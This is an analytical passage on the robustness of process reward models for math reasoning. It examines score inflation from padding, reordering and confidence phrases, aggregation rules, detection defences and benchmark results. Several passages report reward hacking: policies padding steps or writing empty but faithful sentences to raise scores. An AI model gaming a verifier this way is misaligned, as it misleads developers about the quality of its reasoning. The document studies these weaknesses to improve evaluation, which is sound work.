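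Cases A and C have the same mean change, but C is more harmful despite its lower inflation rate. In Case A, scores rise uniformly, so any cut-off between 0.55 and 0.75 still separates correct from incorrect chains. A developer who had already set the cut-off at 0.5 would now accept one incorrect chain, but could fix this by raising the cut-off. In Case C, no cut-off separates the two groups, because an incorrect chain scores 0.7 and a correct one 0.6.

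Even together, the mean change and the inflation rate don't determine how the correlation changes. Adding 0.2 to the scores of only the correct chains gives a mean change of 0.1 and an inflation rate of 50%, and so does adding 0.2 to the scores of only the incorrect chains. The correlation rises to 0.96 in the first case and falls to 0.77 in the second.

Even so, if the six chains were answers to one problem, best-of-N would still pick the same correct chain after each of the three edits in the table.

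### What determines the new correlation

Let S be a chain's old score, D the change and Y the 1/0 correctness label. The new score is S + D. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise together, and it adds up across sums, so:

- cov(S + D, Y) = cov(S, Y) + cov(D, Y)
- var(S + D) = var(S) + var(D) + 2 × cov(S, D)

Dividing the new covariance by the two standard deviations gives the general rule:

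new correlation = [cov(S, Y) + cov(D, Y)] / [sd(Y) × √(var(S) + var(D) + 2 × cov(S, D))]

The mean score change cannot predict the correlation because the average of D does not appear in this expression. The change affects the correlation only through its covariance with correctness, its covariance with the old score, and its variance. If p is the share of correct chains, cov(D, Y) equals p(1 − p) times the difference obtained by subtracting the average change among incorrect chains from the average change among correct ones, so it is negative when incorrect chains gain more.

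In Case C, cov(S, Y) is 0.1 and cov(D, Y) is −0.075, so the covariance falls to 0.025, a quarter of its original value. The variance of the scores also falls, from 0.047 to 0.009, because the low scores rose towards the high ones. The correlation is therefore 0.025 / (0.5 × 0.096) = 0.52.

The same rule is easier to use in terms of the gap between the two group means and the spread, meaning the standard deviation of all the scores:

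new correlation = old correlation × (new gap / old gap) / (new spread / old spread)

The correlation falls when the gap shrinks by a larger proportion than the spread. Case B cuts the gap to a third and leaves the spread unchanged, so a third of the correlation remains. Case C cuts the gap further, to a quarter, but also cuts the spread to 44% of its original size, so 56% of the correlation remains. A reader who sees only the correlation would underestimate how much the gap between the two groups has shrunk in Case C.

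### Noise unrelated to correctness

The noise theorem that Shihab and colleagues prove is the special case where both covariances are zero. The gap stays the same because cov(D, Y) = 0, and the variances add because cov(S, D) = 0, so the correlation is multiplied by the ratio of the old standard deviation to the new one.

The six chains can meet these conditions exactly. Adding 0.1 to the highest and lowest scores in each group and subtracting 0.2 from the middle one gives scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 for the correct chains and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 for the incorrect ones. The gap is still 0.4, but the standard deviation of all six scores has grown from 0.216 to 0.258, so the correlation falls to 0.77. Four of the six chains count as inflated, even though the mean change is zero.

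Shihab and colleagues also assume that the noise averages zero. The result holds without this assumption because the general rule does not depend on the average. If an edit both added noise and raised scores, the correlation would fall by the same amount as it would with zero-average noise.

Statisticians have known this effect since 1904, when Charles Spearman described how measurement error pulls correlations towards zero. In *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) give his formula for errors in both variables, which reduces to the PRM theorem when the label has no error. They point out that this bias does not cancel out as the sample grows. Testing more edited chains would therefore estimate the lowered correlation more precisely, but would not restore the original one.

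They also warn that errors in real measurements are often neither constant nor independent, and there is a specific reason to doubt the assumption for PRM scores. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, a chain scored 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05 but fall by much more, and the reverse is true for a chain scored 0.05. Changes therefore tend to be negative for high scores and positive for low ones. Since a useful PRM gives most of its high scores to correct chains, the changes also tend to be related to correctness.

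Suppose every correct chain scores 0.95 and every incorrect one 0.05, with equal numbers of each. An edit moves each score up or down by 0.2 with equal chance, but scores are limited to between 0 and 1. Correct chains therefore end at 1 or 0.75, and incorrect ones at 0 or 0.25. Although the edit treats both groups the same, correct chains lose 0.075 on average and incorrect ones gain 0.075. Half of the incorrect chains count as inflated, and none of the correct ones do. The correlation falls from 1 to 0.95, which happens to be almost exactly what the theorem gives for changes of this size, even though its assumptions don't hold here. The theorem assumes that the gap between the groups' average scores stays constant and the overall spread of scores widens, but in this example both shrink.

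Because scores lie between 0 and 1, their standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5, which also limits how much uncorrelated noise can lower the correlation. If a PRM's scores start with a standard deviation of 0.45, noise that meets the theorem's conditions cannot lower the correlation below 90% of its old value (0.45 / 0.5). A larger drop would mean that the change in scores was related to correctness, to the old scores, or to both.

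Shihab and colleagues present one plot, of scores before and after they reordered steps, as exactly what the theorem predicts. But they report that scores rose for the corrupted chains and stayed roughly the same for the correct ones. This pattern matches Case C, where the change is related to correctness and the theorem does not apply.

### Inserting steps under the mean

Their other theorem concerns the mean as an aggregation rule. Suppose a chain has k steps with average score a, and an edit inserts m steps with average score b. If the original steps keep their scores, the total goes from ka to ka + mb, spread over k + m steps. The change in the chain score is:

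(ka + mb) / (k + m) − a = m / (k + m) × (b − a)

The score rises only if the inserted steps score above the chain's original average. The pens chain has four steps averaging 0.70. Inserting two steps at 0.95 raises its score by 2/6 × 0.25 = 0.083, to 0.783. It counts as inflated because its threshold is 0.77.

As m grows, the chain score approaches b but never passes it, so a chain can cross the 10% threshold only if b is more than 1.1 times a. The pens chain would need 29 inserted steps scoring 0.78 to cross it, and no number of steps scoring 0.77 would be enough. Longer chains need more inserted steps: a 20-step chain with the same average would need eight at 0.95 instead of two. A test that inserts the same number of steps into every chain therefore pushes short chains over the threshold more easily.

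Restatements will probably sometimes score above average, because a true but redundant sentence contains no error for a PRM to penalize. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), the step scorer checked only whether each sentence was faithful to the source text, and the policy learned to write correct sentences that added no information. *CoLD* (2025) found that PRMs gave higher scores to longer versions of steps with the same logical content, so a wordy restatement might also score higher because of its length.

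*ScalePRM* (2025) reports a policy that exploited its reward formula during training. The share of steps judged correct made up 40% of the reward, and the policy raised that share by splitting simple operations into excessive sub-steps.

The theorem alone does not predict a loss of correlation. Shihab and colleagues expect the correlation to fall, with little change in the mean score, if restatements score close to the chain average. But if each restatement scores exactly the average of its chain, no chain's score changes, so the correlation cannot fall.

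The correlation also doesn't fall if inserted steps score the same in every chain and all chains are equally long. Suppose an edit doubles the number of steps in each of the six chains, and every inserted step scores 0.5. Each chain score moves halfway to 0.5, so the correct chains now score 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, and the incorrect ones 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. All the incorrect chains count as inflated, the correct ones have lost 0.1 on average, and the mean change across all six is zero. The correlation is still 0.93 because the gap between the correct and incorrect means has halved, and so has the spread of the scores.

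The smaller gap does make the scores more sensitive to noise. The noise that lowered the original correlation from 0.93 to 0.77 would lower this one to 0.56 at the same standard deviation.

The correlation falls only if the insertion affects chains unevenly. Restatements might score above average in some chains and below average in others, for reasons unrelated to correctness. Differences in chain length can also lower the correlation. If correct chains have 12 steps and incorrect ones have four, inserting four steps that score 0.9 into every chain lowers the correlation to 0.82, because the scores of the shorter, incorrect chains move further towards 0.9.

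### Inserting steps under other rules

The other common rules respond differently. The table shows how inserting two steps before the last step affects the pens chain when the original scores stay fixed.

| Aggregation rule | Before | Two steps at 0.95 | Two steps at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.130 | 0.117 | 0.001 |
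| Last step | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Inserting steps into a chain cannot raise its minimum step score, because the weakest original step is still there, but it lowers the minimum if an inserted step scores even lower. It cannot raise the product either, provided that step scores lie between 0 and 1, as *VersaPRM* (2025) requires in its definition of a PRM, because each inserted step then multiplies the product by at most 1. The last-step score can change only if someone appends a sentence after the final step, in which case that sentence's score becomes the score of the whole chain.

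The geometric mean removes the product's bias against long chains, but inserted steps can raise it. Here they raise it by 17%, more than they raise the ordinary mean, because the geometric mean started lower. *StrictPRMBench* shows that removing a step raises the geometric mean exactly when the step scored below it. Leaving out steps can therefore raise the product, and padding can raise either mean.

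Adding up the step scores is more prone to inflation than any of these rules. Every step with a positive score raises the sum, however low the score, so two more steps at 0.10 each would raise the pens chain from 2.8 to 3.0. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) make this point about training rewards in *Stop Summation*. The possible range of a sum grows with the number of steps, while the range of a minimum is the same as for a single step.

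Shihab and colleagues used the mean of the step scores even for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues developed and evaluated with the product. Under the product, the same insertions could raise a chain's score only by changing the PRM's scores for the original steps.

Inserted steps can weaken a score's correlation with correctness even under a scoring rule that prevents them from raising the score. Suppose each of the six scores is the minimum of its chain's step scores, and an edit inserts a step that scores 0.25 into every chain. The three correct chains and two of the incorrect ones all fall to 0.25, so the chains that scored highest lose the most. The third incorrect chain stays at 0.2. The inflation rate is zero, but the correlation drops from 0.93 to 0.45.

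### When the PRM rescores later steps

This arithmetic holds the original step scores fixed, but a real PRM rescores the edited chain. PRMs such as those Tiwari and colleagues tested score each step from the text up to that point, so an inserted step can change the scores of later steps but not earlier ones.

Shihab and colleagues build the same dependence into their definition of a mean-aggregated PRM. Their proof nevertheless carries the original scores over unchanged. The complete expression for the mean needs a second term:

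change = m / (k + m) × (b − a) + (total change in later step scores) / (k + m)

Inserting the two steps scored 0.95 after step 2 of the pens chain would raise the mean by 0.083 if the other scores stayed the same. If the PRM then lowers step 4 from 0.8 to 0.3, the second term is −0.083 and the mean returns to 0.70. If it instead raises the wrong step from 0.2 to 0.5 and step 4 from 0.8 to 0.9, the mean reaches 0.85.

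With those higher scores, the other rules no longer prevent inflation either. The minimum rises from 0.20 to 0.50, the product from 0.13 to 0.33, and the last-step score from 0.80 to 0.90. The two inserted steps reduce the product by about 10%, but it still rises if the PRM raises the wrong step's score from 0.20 to just 0.23.

The position of an inserted step now also matters. The pens chain's minimum score can rise only if the new step is inserted before step 3, because otherwise the PRM scores step 3 in the same context as before. A step inserted just before the final step can change only one of the original scores, the final step's, but the last-step rule uses that score for the whole chain.

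When a chain's score rises after a step is inserted, the rise combines the effect of the aggregation rule with the effect of the PRM rescoring the original steps in their new context. Researchers can separate the two if they keep the step scores from before and after the edit. They first calculate the edited chain's score with the original steps at their old values, then attribute the remaining change to rescoring. *StrictPRMBench* does this for deletions when the chain score is the product of the step scores, and notes that rescoring can outweigh the gain from multiplying fewer numbers. It does not estimate how often this happens, and its public records lack the main set of step scores for the edited chains.

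## Tests with edits that leave correctness unchanged

Researchers have tried edits like these on thousands of chains. Shihab and colleagues inserted restatements, reordered steps and added confident phrases, then measured score inflation and how much the correlation with correctness fell. Tiwari and colleagues mostly changed the wording inside steps and measured only how far scores moved. Their results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B seem to conflict. The model gave inflated scores to almost half the chains in one test, but its scores barely changed in the other.

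### The EST-PRM test set

Shihab and colleagues took 400 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500 (a subset of MATH), and 200 from PRMBench, a benchmark of step-level errors. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote five chains for each problem. It then corrupted half of these 5,000 chains by changing one step near the middle of a correct chain, for example by flipping a sign, and continuing from the mistake to a wrong final answer. After the researchers removed unusable chains, 4,687 remained. At most about half of these are correct, because the corrupted chains all end in wrong answers and Llama may have made its own mistakes in the others.

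They applied three kinds of edit:

- Step insertion adds template sentences that restate earlier results, starting with phrases such as "To summarise the progress so far".
- Reordering moves steps that do not depend on each other. A chain that finds a = 6, then b = 4, then a + b = 10 can start with b instead.
- Confidence phrases go in front of every step, for example "clearly", "trivially" or "by definition".

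The reordering edit used a program to track where each chain defines its variables, so that no step could move ahead of one it relied on. Within those limits, one version reversed the steps, and two others moved the step with the highest PRM score towards the front or the back. Those two versions therefore depended on the scores they were meant to test. Unless a single PRM supplied those scores throughout, each PRM also received different reordered chains, which makes comparisons between PRMs less direct.

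Three graduate researchers checked 500 edited chains without knowing the PRM scores or the type of edit.

| Edit | Final answer unchanged | Reasoning still valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step insertion | 99.2% | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Reordering | 94.1% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Confidence phrases | 99.8% | 98.9% | 1.1% |

Shihab and colleagues write that reordering preserves the final answer by construction, but the annotators judged that the answer had changed in 5.9% of chains. The researchers removed the invalid chains that the annotators found, but the annotators did not check most chains. If the unchecked chains were invalid at the same rate, about one in nine reordered chains in the main results had broken reasoning. A PRM is right to lower its score for such a chain. Such chains probably explain little of the correlation loss for Math-Shepherd, though, because its scores for correct chains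 reportedly stayed about the same after reordering.

### Inflation rates and correlation losses

Shihab and colleagues tested five PRM-style models. For comparison, they also tested a critic, Llama-3-8B-Instruct prompted to give 1 to a flawless chain and 0 to any other. In the table, "loss" is the correlation loss and "rate" is the score-inflation rate.

| Model | Correlation before | Insertion: loss | Insertion: rate | Reordering: loss | Reordering: rate | Phrases: loss | Phrases: rate |
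|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 22.4% | 0.152 | 32.8% | 0.011 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 47.6% | 0.035 | 21.5% | 0.015 | 13.9% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | 1.9% | −0.014 | 1.4% | 0.002 | 2.8% |
| Skywork-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 11.8% | 0.115 | 30.2% | 0.020 | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 38.8% | 0.049 | 15.1% | 0.010 | 8.1% |
| Llama critic | 0.340 | 0.010 | – | 0.014 | – | 0.006 | – |

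Qwen's PRM has the highest inflation rate in the table, 47.6% under step insertion, but its correlation with correctness fell by only 0.089. Math-Shepherd's correlation fell by 0.128 with less than half the inflation rate, and its mean score fell by 0.027. The two PRMs therefore rank in opposite order on inflation rate and correlation loss. Qwen's PRM also had the higher correlation after the edit, at 0.345 compared with 0.253.

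The two measures disagree less with reordering, where they rank the five PRMs the same except that Qwen's and DeepSeek's swap places. They probably disagree more with insertion because, under the mean, inserted steps can raise many scores without much changing the order of the scores.

Shihab and colleagues do not report how many of the inflated chains were correct, but many probably were, and higher scores do less harm on correct chains. According to Qwen's page for the model, step scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, so a chain that starts above 0.909 cannot count as inflated. If the PRM had scored nearly all correct chains that highly, the 47.6% would consist almost entirely of incorrect ones, but a PRM that separated the two groups so cleanly should have had a correlation well above 0.434 before the edit.

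The paper gives mean score changes only for Math-Shepherd: −0.027 for insertion, +0.021 for reordering and −0.003 for confidence phrases. For the other PRMs, a high inflation rate could come from a general rise in scores or from larger changes in both directions.

RLHFlow's PRM looks robust by both measures. Its correlation started too low to fall much, as Shihab and colleagues point out, but that does not explain why it rose from 0.100 to 0.159 after insertion. The 95% interval on that change is ±0.021, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. It may have happened because restating a wrong result gives the PRM another chance to mark it down. The low starting correlation does not explain the low inflation rates either. A PRM that scored almost every chain above 0.909 could have both a low correlation and low inflation rates, but the paper does not report the average scores needed to check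 this.

The critic's correlation fell very little under any edit. After insertion, however, it was 0.330, lower than that of Qwen's PRM (0.345) or Skywork's (0.364), so the small loss is a poor reason to prefer the critic. Shihab and colleagues present the critic as a comparison and do not recommend it over PRMs.

Confidence phrases had little effect on any model's correlation. Math-Shepherd's correlation fell by 0.011, about the same as the 0.012 drop from neutral filler, so there is no sign that sounding confident mattered. The filler result also suggests that added text alone does not explain the much larger loss from restatements. Shihab and colleagues describe a second control, reordering steps at random and ignoring dependencies, but they publish no result for it. It is therefore unclear how Math-Shepherd's loss of 0.152 compares with the effect of random reordering.

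Qwen's PRM lost 0.108 under insertion on GSM8K, compared with 0.089 overall. The researchers attribute the larger drop to GSM8K's shorter chains, in which each inserted step has more weight in the average. The arithmetic supports that explanation, but the difference is within the ±0.021 margin of error.

### Noise or selective inflation

Reordering cut Math-Shepherd's correlation from 0.381 to 0.229. Shihab and colleagues attribute this to noise unrelated to correctness, the situation their noise theorem describes. The theorem can be turned around to find how much noise such a loss would need:

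noise variance / original score variance = (0.381 / 0.229)² − 1 = 1.77

The edit would have to add almost 1.8 times the scores' original variance, increasing their standard deviation by two-thirds. That is a large increase for an edit that only moves existing steps, especially when the chain score is an average over all of them.

The researchers also reported that scores rose mainly for incorrect chains. This selective inflation, which the theorem rules out, can reduce the correlation even without noise.

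The published mean change gives a rough idea of how much it could explain. If half the chains are incorrect and only their scores rose, the overall rise of 0.021 means those scores rose by 0.042 on average. The effect of that gain depends on how far apart the mean scores of correct and incorrect chains were before the edit, which the paper does not report. The table assumes that the spread within each group stays the same.

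| Gap between group means before the edit | Correlation before | Correlation after incorrect chains gain 0.042 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Selective inflation alone would account for the whole loss if the starting gap were 0.10, but a larger gap would mean that noise or some other change also contributed.

The correlation of 0.381 is hard to reconcile with Shihab and colleagues' description of the two groups as well separated before the edit. If half the chains are correct and scores are equally spread in both groups, this correlation implies that the group means are only about 0.8 standard deviations apart, so the groups overlap heavily.

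The right remedy depends on the cause. A developer could reduce noise by scoring a chain in several permitted orders and averaging the results. Averaging would not remove a consistent tendency to score incorrect chains higher after reordering. A policy trained on the scores could also learn to exploit this tendency because, unlike pure noise, it is consistent.

### Attempts to detect the edits

Shihab and colleagues tried three simple defences on Math-Shepherd. The AUROC in this table measures how well a defence separates edited chains from unedited ones, not correct chains from incorrect ones.

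| Defence | Insertions flagged | Reorderings flagged | Unedited chains flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM combined with a critic | 19% | 34% | 5–6% | 0.72 |
| Length penalty | 13% | 22% | 4–5% | 0.63 |
| Comparison with normal scores | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.53 |

The combined defence takes the lower of the PRM's score and the critic's. It flags an edited chain if this lower score is more than 10% above the PRM's score for the unedited chain. The length penalty subtracts 0.02 per step from both scores before applying the same 10% rule.

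Both defences need the score of the original chain. An experimenter has that score, but a developer who receives a padded chain from a policy has no unpadded version to compare it with. As described, the defences can measure whether a known edit raised a score, but they could not screen a policy's chains for padding.

The combined defence has another problem if the critic gives only 0 or 1, as it did in the main test. When the critic rejects a chain, the lower of the two scores is 0, so the chain is never flagged. The defence would therefore fail to flag the most harmful case, an incorrect chain with an inflated score, whenever the critic rejected it. Using the lower score as the chain's actual score would make more sense, because the critic's rejection would then count against the chain.

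The remaining defence compares an edited chain's score with scores from 1,000 unedited chains. According to the formula given by Shihab and colleagues, it flags unusually low scores, so an inflated score could not trigger it, however high. Its failure is therefore not evidence against outlier detection in general. The paper instead explains the failure by noting that edited chains do not score above the normal range.

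### Which models the results describe

Some of the model names in the EST-PRM study do not match any published PRM. Shihab and colleagues tested an 8B Skywork PRM, but Skywork lists PRMs only at 1.5B and 7B, and the 8B model in the same series is a chat model. DeepSeek's collection of DeepSeek-Math models contains no PRM. Shihab and colleagues call both models "PRM-style" verifiers and used their own adapter code to get scores from them, so they may have converted other models into scorers.

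It is also unclear which RLHFlow model the study tested. The study lists Llama3.1-8B-PRM, which RLHFlow has published, but cites a different RLHFlow PRM, trained on the Deepseek-PRM-Data dataset. The study identifies Math-Shepherd and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B clearly, so their results are the easiest to compare with other work.

Even for those two, the results depend on the aggregation rule. Shihab and colleagues averaged the step scores for every PRM, as Skywork does in its own best-of-N evaluations. But Zhang and colleagues multiplied the step scores for Qwen's PRM, so the 47.6% inflation rate may not apply when its scores are combined that way.

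The test also covers only mathematics, and a single language model wrote all the chains. The edits follow fixed rules, and Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who adapted its edits to raise the score might find further weaknesses. No independent group seems to have published a replication as of December 2026.

### Changes to the wording

Tiwari and colleagues used GPT-4o to edit the solutions in ProcessBench. The resulting benchmark, PRM-BiasBench, has four kinds of harmless edit and four that should lower the score. They measured the average change in the chain score, which was the lowest step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the last step's score for Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM.

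| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | no | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | no | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the steps more concise | no | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | no | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to the reasoning | yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
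| Remove the question | yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The harmless edits barely changed the scores. The reordering here is much milder than in EST-PRM because every step stays in its place. It might turn "Josh had 2 apples and got 2 more, so he has 4" into "Josh has 4 apples, since he had 2 and got 2 more".

The procedure for checking the edits may make these averages slightly too small. GPT-4o checked every edit, but people reviewed only those that had changed the score by more than 0.5, and could exclude faulty ones. An edit that accidentally altered the mathematics was therefore more likely to be caught if it had changed the PRM's score by a large amount.

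The damaging edits had much less consistent effects. Adding a false assumption lowered Qwen's scores by 0.78 on average but Skywork's by only 0.15. Part of this difference may come from what the two PRMs estimate. Tiwari and colleagues describe Qwen's PRM as looking for the first wrong step and Skywork's as predicting whether the chain will reach the right answer. In one example, GPT-4o added the unsupported assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20, after which the solution continued as before. Such an assumption should lower the score from the first kind of PRM, but there is less reason for it to lower the score from the second kind if the calculation is unaffected.

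Changing the numbers in the question but not the solution is a fairer test of both PRMs, because the solution's answer will then usually be wrong. Scores from Skywork's PRM fell by 0.45 on average, about half as much as those from Qwen's.

An average can also hide chains in which the PRM missed the error completely. Tiwari and colleagues report that Qwen's PRM cut some scores by almost 1 after a false assumption but hardly changed others. If every chain belonged to one of these two groups, an average fall of 0.78 would mean that the PRM missed the assumption in about one chain in five.

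The results for unrelated questions are less clear, because the paper's text and summary statistics conflict. According to the text, Skywork's PRM reliably lowers its score when the question is mismatched, most often by about 0.8, while Qwen's PRM largely fails to. But the statistics show a larger average drop for Qwen's PRM. Skywork's mean change is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of chains can have lost 0.8 or more.

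These edits only partly support Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that current PRMs detect fluent writing and do not verify reasoning. Qwen's PRM mostly ignored changes of style and reacted strongly to changed numbers and false assumptions, as a PRM that checks reasoning should. Stronger support comes from training runs, in which a policy could search for the PRM's weaknesses.

### Longer steps and extra steps

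Qwen's PRM had an inflation rate of 47.6% when Shihab and colleagues added restatements, but its scores changed by an average of −0.01 when Tiwari and colleagues made the steps wordier. Comparing a rate with an average does not fully explain this gap, although the two can differ even on the same data, as Math-Shepherd's results show. The changes from wordier steps had a standard deviation of only 0.02, so at most 10% of chains can have gained more than 0.05, whatever the distribution. Any chain starting at 0.5 or higher would need to gain at least 0.05 to count as inflated.

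A more important difference between the edits is that inserting a restatement adds another step score to the average, while making a step wordier leaves the number of scores unchanged.

Tiwari and colleagues also used the minimum, which an added score cannot raise, so their results are compatible with a high inflation rate under the mean.

The starting scores probably matter too. Changing the numbers in the question lowered Qwen's scores by 0.85 on average, so those chains must have started at an average of at least 0.85. If the harmless edits were made to similar chains, most scores had little room to rise. The near-zero changes would then show that rewording does not lower high scores, but would be weak evidence that it cannot raise low ones. EST-PRM includes many incorrect chains, whose scores should have more room to rise.

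Researchers could easily compare aggregation rules by inserting the same restatements into the same chains, then calculating the mean, minimum and product from one set of step scores. Any difference between the results would come from the aggregation rule. Shihab and colleagues already have step scores from before and after each insertion, so they could do this without running the PRMs again.

*CoLD* (2025) complicates the claim that wordier steps have no effect. It lengthened steps by repeating the text or having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite it at greater length, without changing the number of steps. In a manual check of 300 rewrites, 95.3% kept their meaning. The rewritten steps tended to score higher, but the paper shows this only in a plot and gives no average change. It also doesn't report repeated text separately, which would be useful because a rewrite by a strong model may explain a step more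 clearly, whereas repetition adds nothing.

The researchers then gave PRMs 16 chains per problem, eight originals and eight lengthened versions, and selected the chain with the highest minimum step score. To correct for length, they trained a small model to estimate how much of each score came from length and wordiness, then subtracted both that amount and a direct penalty for long steps. The table shows the results for chains originally written by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Lengths are averages across the two datasets.

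| PRM | MATH500 accuracy | GSM-Plus accuracy | Length of selected chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 46.4% → 47.2% | 72.3% → 72.5% | 364 → 295 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 45.0% → 49.0% | 73.9% → 74.4% | 440 → 274 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 49.0% → 50.6% | 73.5% → 73.8% | 427 → 260 |

Qwen's PRM gained four percentage points on MATH500, but most of the other improvements were below one point. When another model, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, generated the chains, the correction made EurusPRM slightly worse on both datasets. A simple length penalty on the researchers' own PRM shortened the selected chains but did not improve accuracy on MATH500. The correction clearly reduces the preference for long chains, but this preference seems to account for only some of the wrong selections.

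Tiwari and colleagues and *CoLD* both used the minimum with Qwen's PRM, so aggregation cannot explain why length appeared to matter in only one of the tests. Part of the reason may be that one test measured scores and the other selected answers. If the longer version of a chain scores 0.901 and the original scores 0.900, best-of-N picks the longer one, but a change of 0.001 would not be visible in a table of averages. The edits also differed, since Tiwari and colleagues did not test repeated text.

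Preferring the longer version of the same chain does not change the final answer. Accuracy falls only when added length makes a wrong chain score higher than a right one. This helps explain why the correction could shorten the selected chains by up to 40% while changing accuracy much less.

### Removing the question

Deleting the question doesn't change whether a chain is correct, but it removes information the PRM may need to judge the chain. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much PRMs rely on the question by removing it, replacing it with one from another problem, or changing its numbers. They also deleted parts of the solution.

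Removing the question changed scores less than any other edit did. Changing the question's numbers had a particularly large effect on GSM8K. Of the deletions, leaving only the final answer changed scores most. Xu and colleagues recorded only the absolute size of each change, so these results do not show whether scores rose or fell.

They also measured how the edits affected best-of-N selection, using the last step's score. The table gives the average accuracy across four mathematics benchmarks.

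| What the PRM received | Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | Skywork 7B, best of 16 | RLHFlow, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PRM selection | 64.4% | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Original question | 66.5% | 67.4% | 33.0% |
| No question | 66.1% | 67.2% | 31.1% |
| Question from another problem | 65.4% | 64.7% | 23.2% |

The losses from removing the question look small partly because selection raised accuracy only modestly to begin with. With RLHFlow's PRM, selection raised accuracy by 8.2 percentage points with the question and 6.3 without it, so omitting the question removed almost a quarter of the gain. With Skywork's larger PRM, almost all of a three-point gain remained.

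Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is consistent, not whether it follows from the question. Replacing the question with an unrelated one introduces a contradiction, which would explain why it does more damage than removing the question. With RLHFlow's PRM, selection became worse than it was without a PRM.

But a PRM that checks reasoning properly might also do well without the question. Solutions usually repeat the numbers they need, and many errors, such as dividing 42 by 6 and getting 8, are visible from the solution alone. A PRM needs the question to catch a solution that misreads it and then reasons correctly from the wrong facts. A test limited to such solutions would give a clearer answer than an average over all kinds of errors.

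Tiwari and colleagues found that removing the question lowered the scores of Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM by 0.20 on average, while Xu and colleagues found that it reduced the same PRM's best-of-16 accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The two groups used different solutions, but the results are compatible, because best-of-N picks mostly the same answers if every candidate's score falls by a similar amount. With a fixed cut-off, though, a fall of 0.20 could lead a developer to reject many correct chains.

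## High scores for wrong steps

A developer who rejects every step below a cut-off turns scores into decisions. With a cut-off of 0.5, a PRM accepts steps 1, 2 and 4 of the pens chain and rejects step 3. An overly high score then does harm only if it lifts a wrong step over the cut-off. Four measures describe how good the decisions are:

- true positive rate = the share of correct steps that the PRM accepts
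- false positive rate = the share of wrong steps that it accepts
- precision = the share of accepted steps that are correct
- F1 = the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, or 2 × precision × rate / (precision + rate)

The false negative rate is the share of correct steps that the PRM rejects, so it equals 1 minus the true positive rate.

Precision can look good because most steps are correct. Suppose a PRM accepts 95% of correct steps and 70% of wrong ones. Given 900 correct steps and 100 wrong ones, it accepts 855 of the correct steps and 70 of the wrong ones, for a precision of 92%. Accepting every step would give 90%. With 500 steps of each kind, the same PRM's precision is only 58%.

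F1 for correct steps is 94%, so it does not reveal the problem either. F1 for wrong steps is more informative. The PRM catches 30 of the 100 wrong steps and mistakenly rejects 45 correct ones, which gives an F1 of 34%.

### ProcessBench

On ProcessBench, a PRM's answer is the first step that scores below the cut-off, or "no error" if no step does. The 3,400 chains cover problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Three to five experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics read each chain. Zheng and colleagues kept a chain only if three experts agreed, and discarded about 30% of the chains during annotation.

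The selected chains are split equally between right and wrong final answers, which makes it easy to count how often a chain with a right answer contains a wrong step.

| Source of problems | Chains with right answers | Of these, with a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

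Twelve Qwen and Llama models from 2024 or earlier generated these chains, so the shares are weak evidence of how often current models make such errors.

ProcessBench's F1 is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed chains and its accuracy on correct chains, so it does not use precision. The model must name the right step in a flawed chain and accept every step in a correct one.

One of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues trained, using the Math-Shepherd data, shows why they used the harmonic mean instead of the ordinary average. It accepted 95.0% of the correct Omni-MATH chains but found the first error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones. The ordinary average of these scores is 49.5, almost the same as the 50 that a PRM would get for accepting everything, while the harmonic mean is 7.7. Overall accuracy can hide this failure too, since the PRM would be right about 90% of the time on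 a test set where 95% of the chains were correct. On GSM8K, it found 46.4% of the first errors, so a test limited to easy problems would have hidden most of the weakness.

The harmonic mean penalizes the opposite fault, rejecting correct chains, just as heavily. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted as a critic, found 32.4% of the first errors in OlympiadBench but accepted only 1.5% of the correct chains, so its F1 was 2.8.

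F1 doesn't show whether a model tends to miss errors or reject correct reasoning. On OlympiadBench, GPT-4o and a PRM trained on PRM800K had similar F1 scores (51.4 and 50.7), but the PRM accepted 87.3% of the correct chains and found 35.7% of the errors, while GPT-4o accepted 58.4% and found 45.8%.

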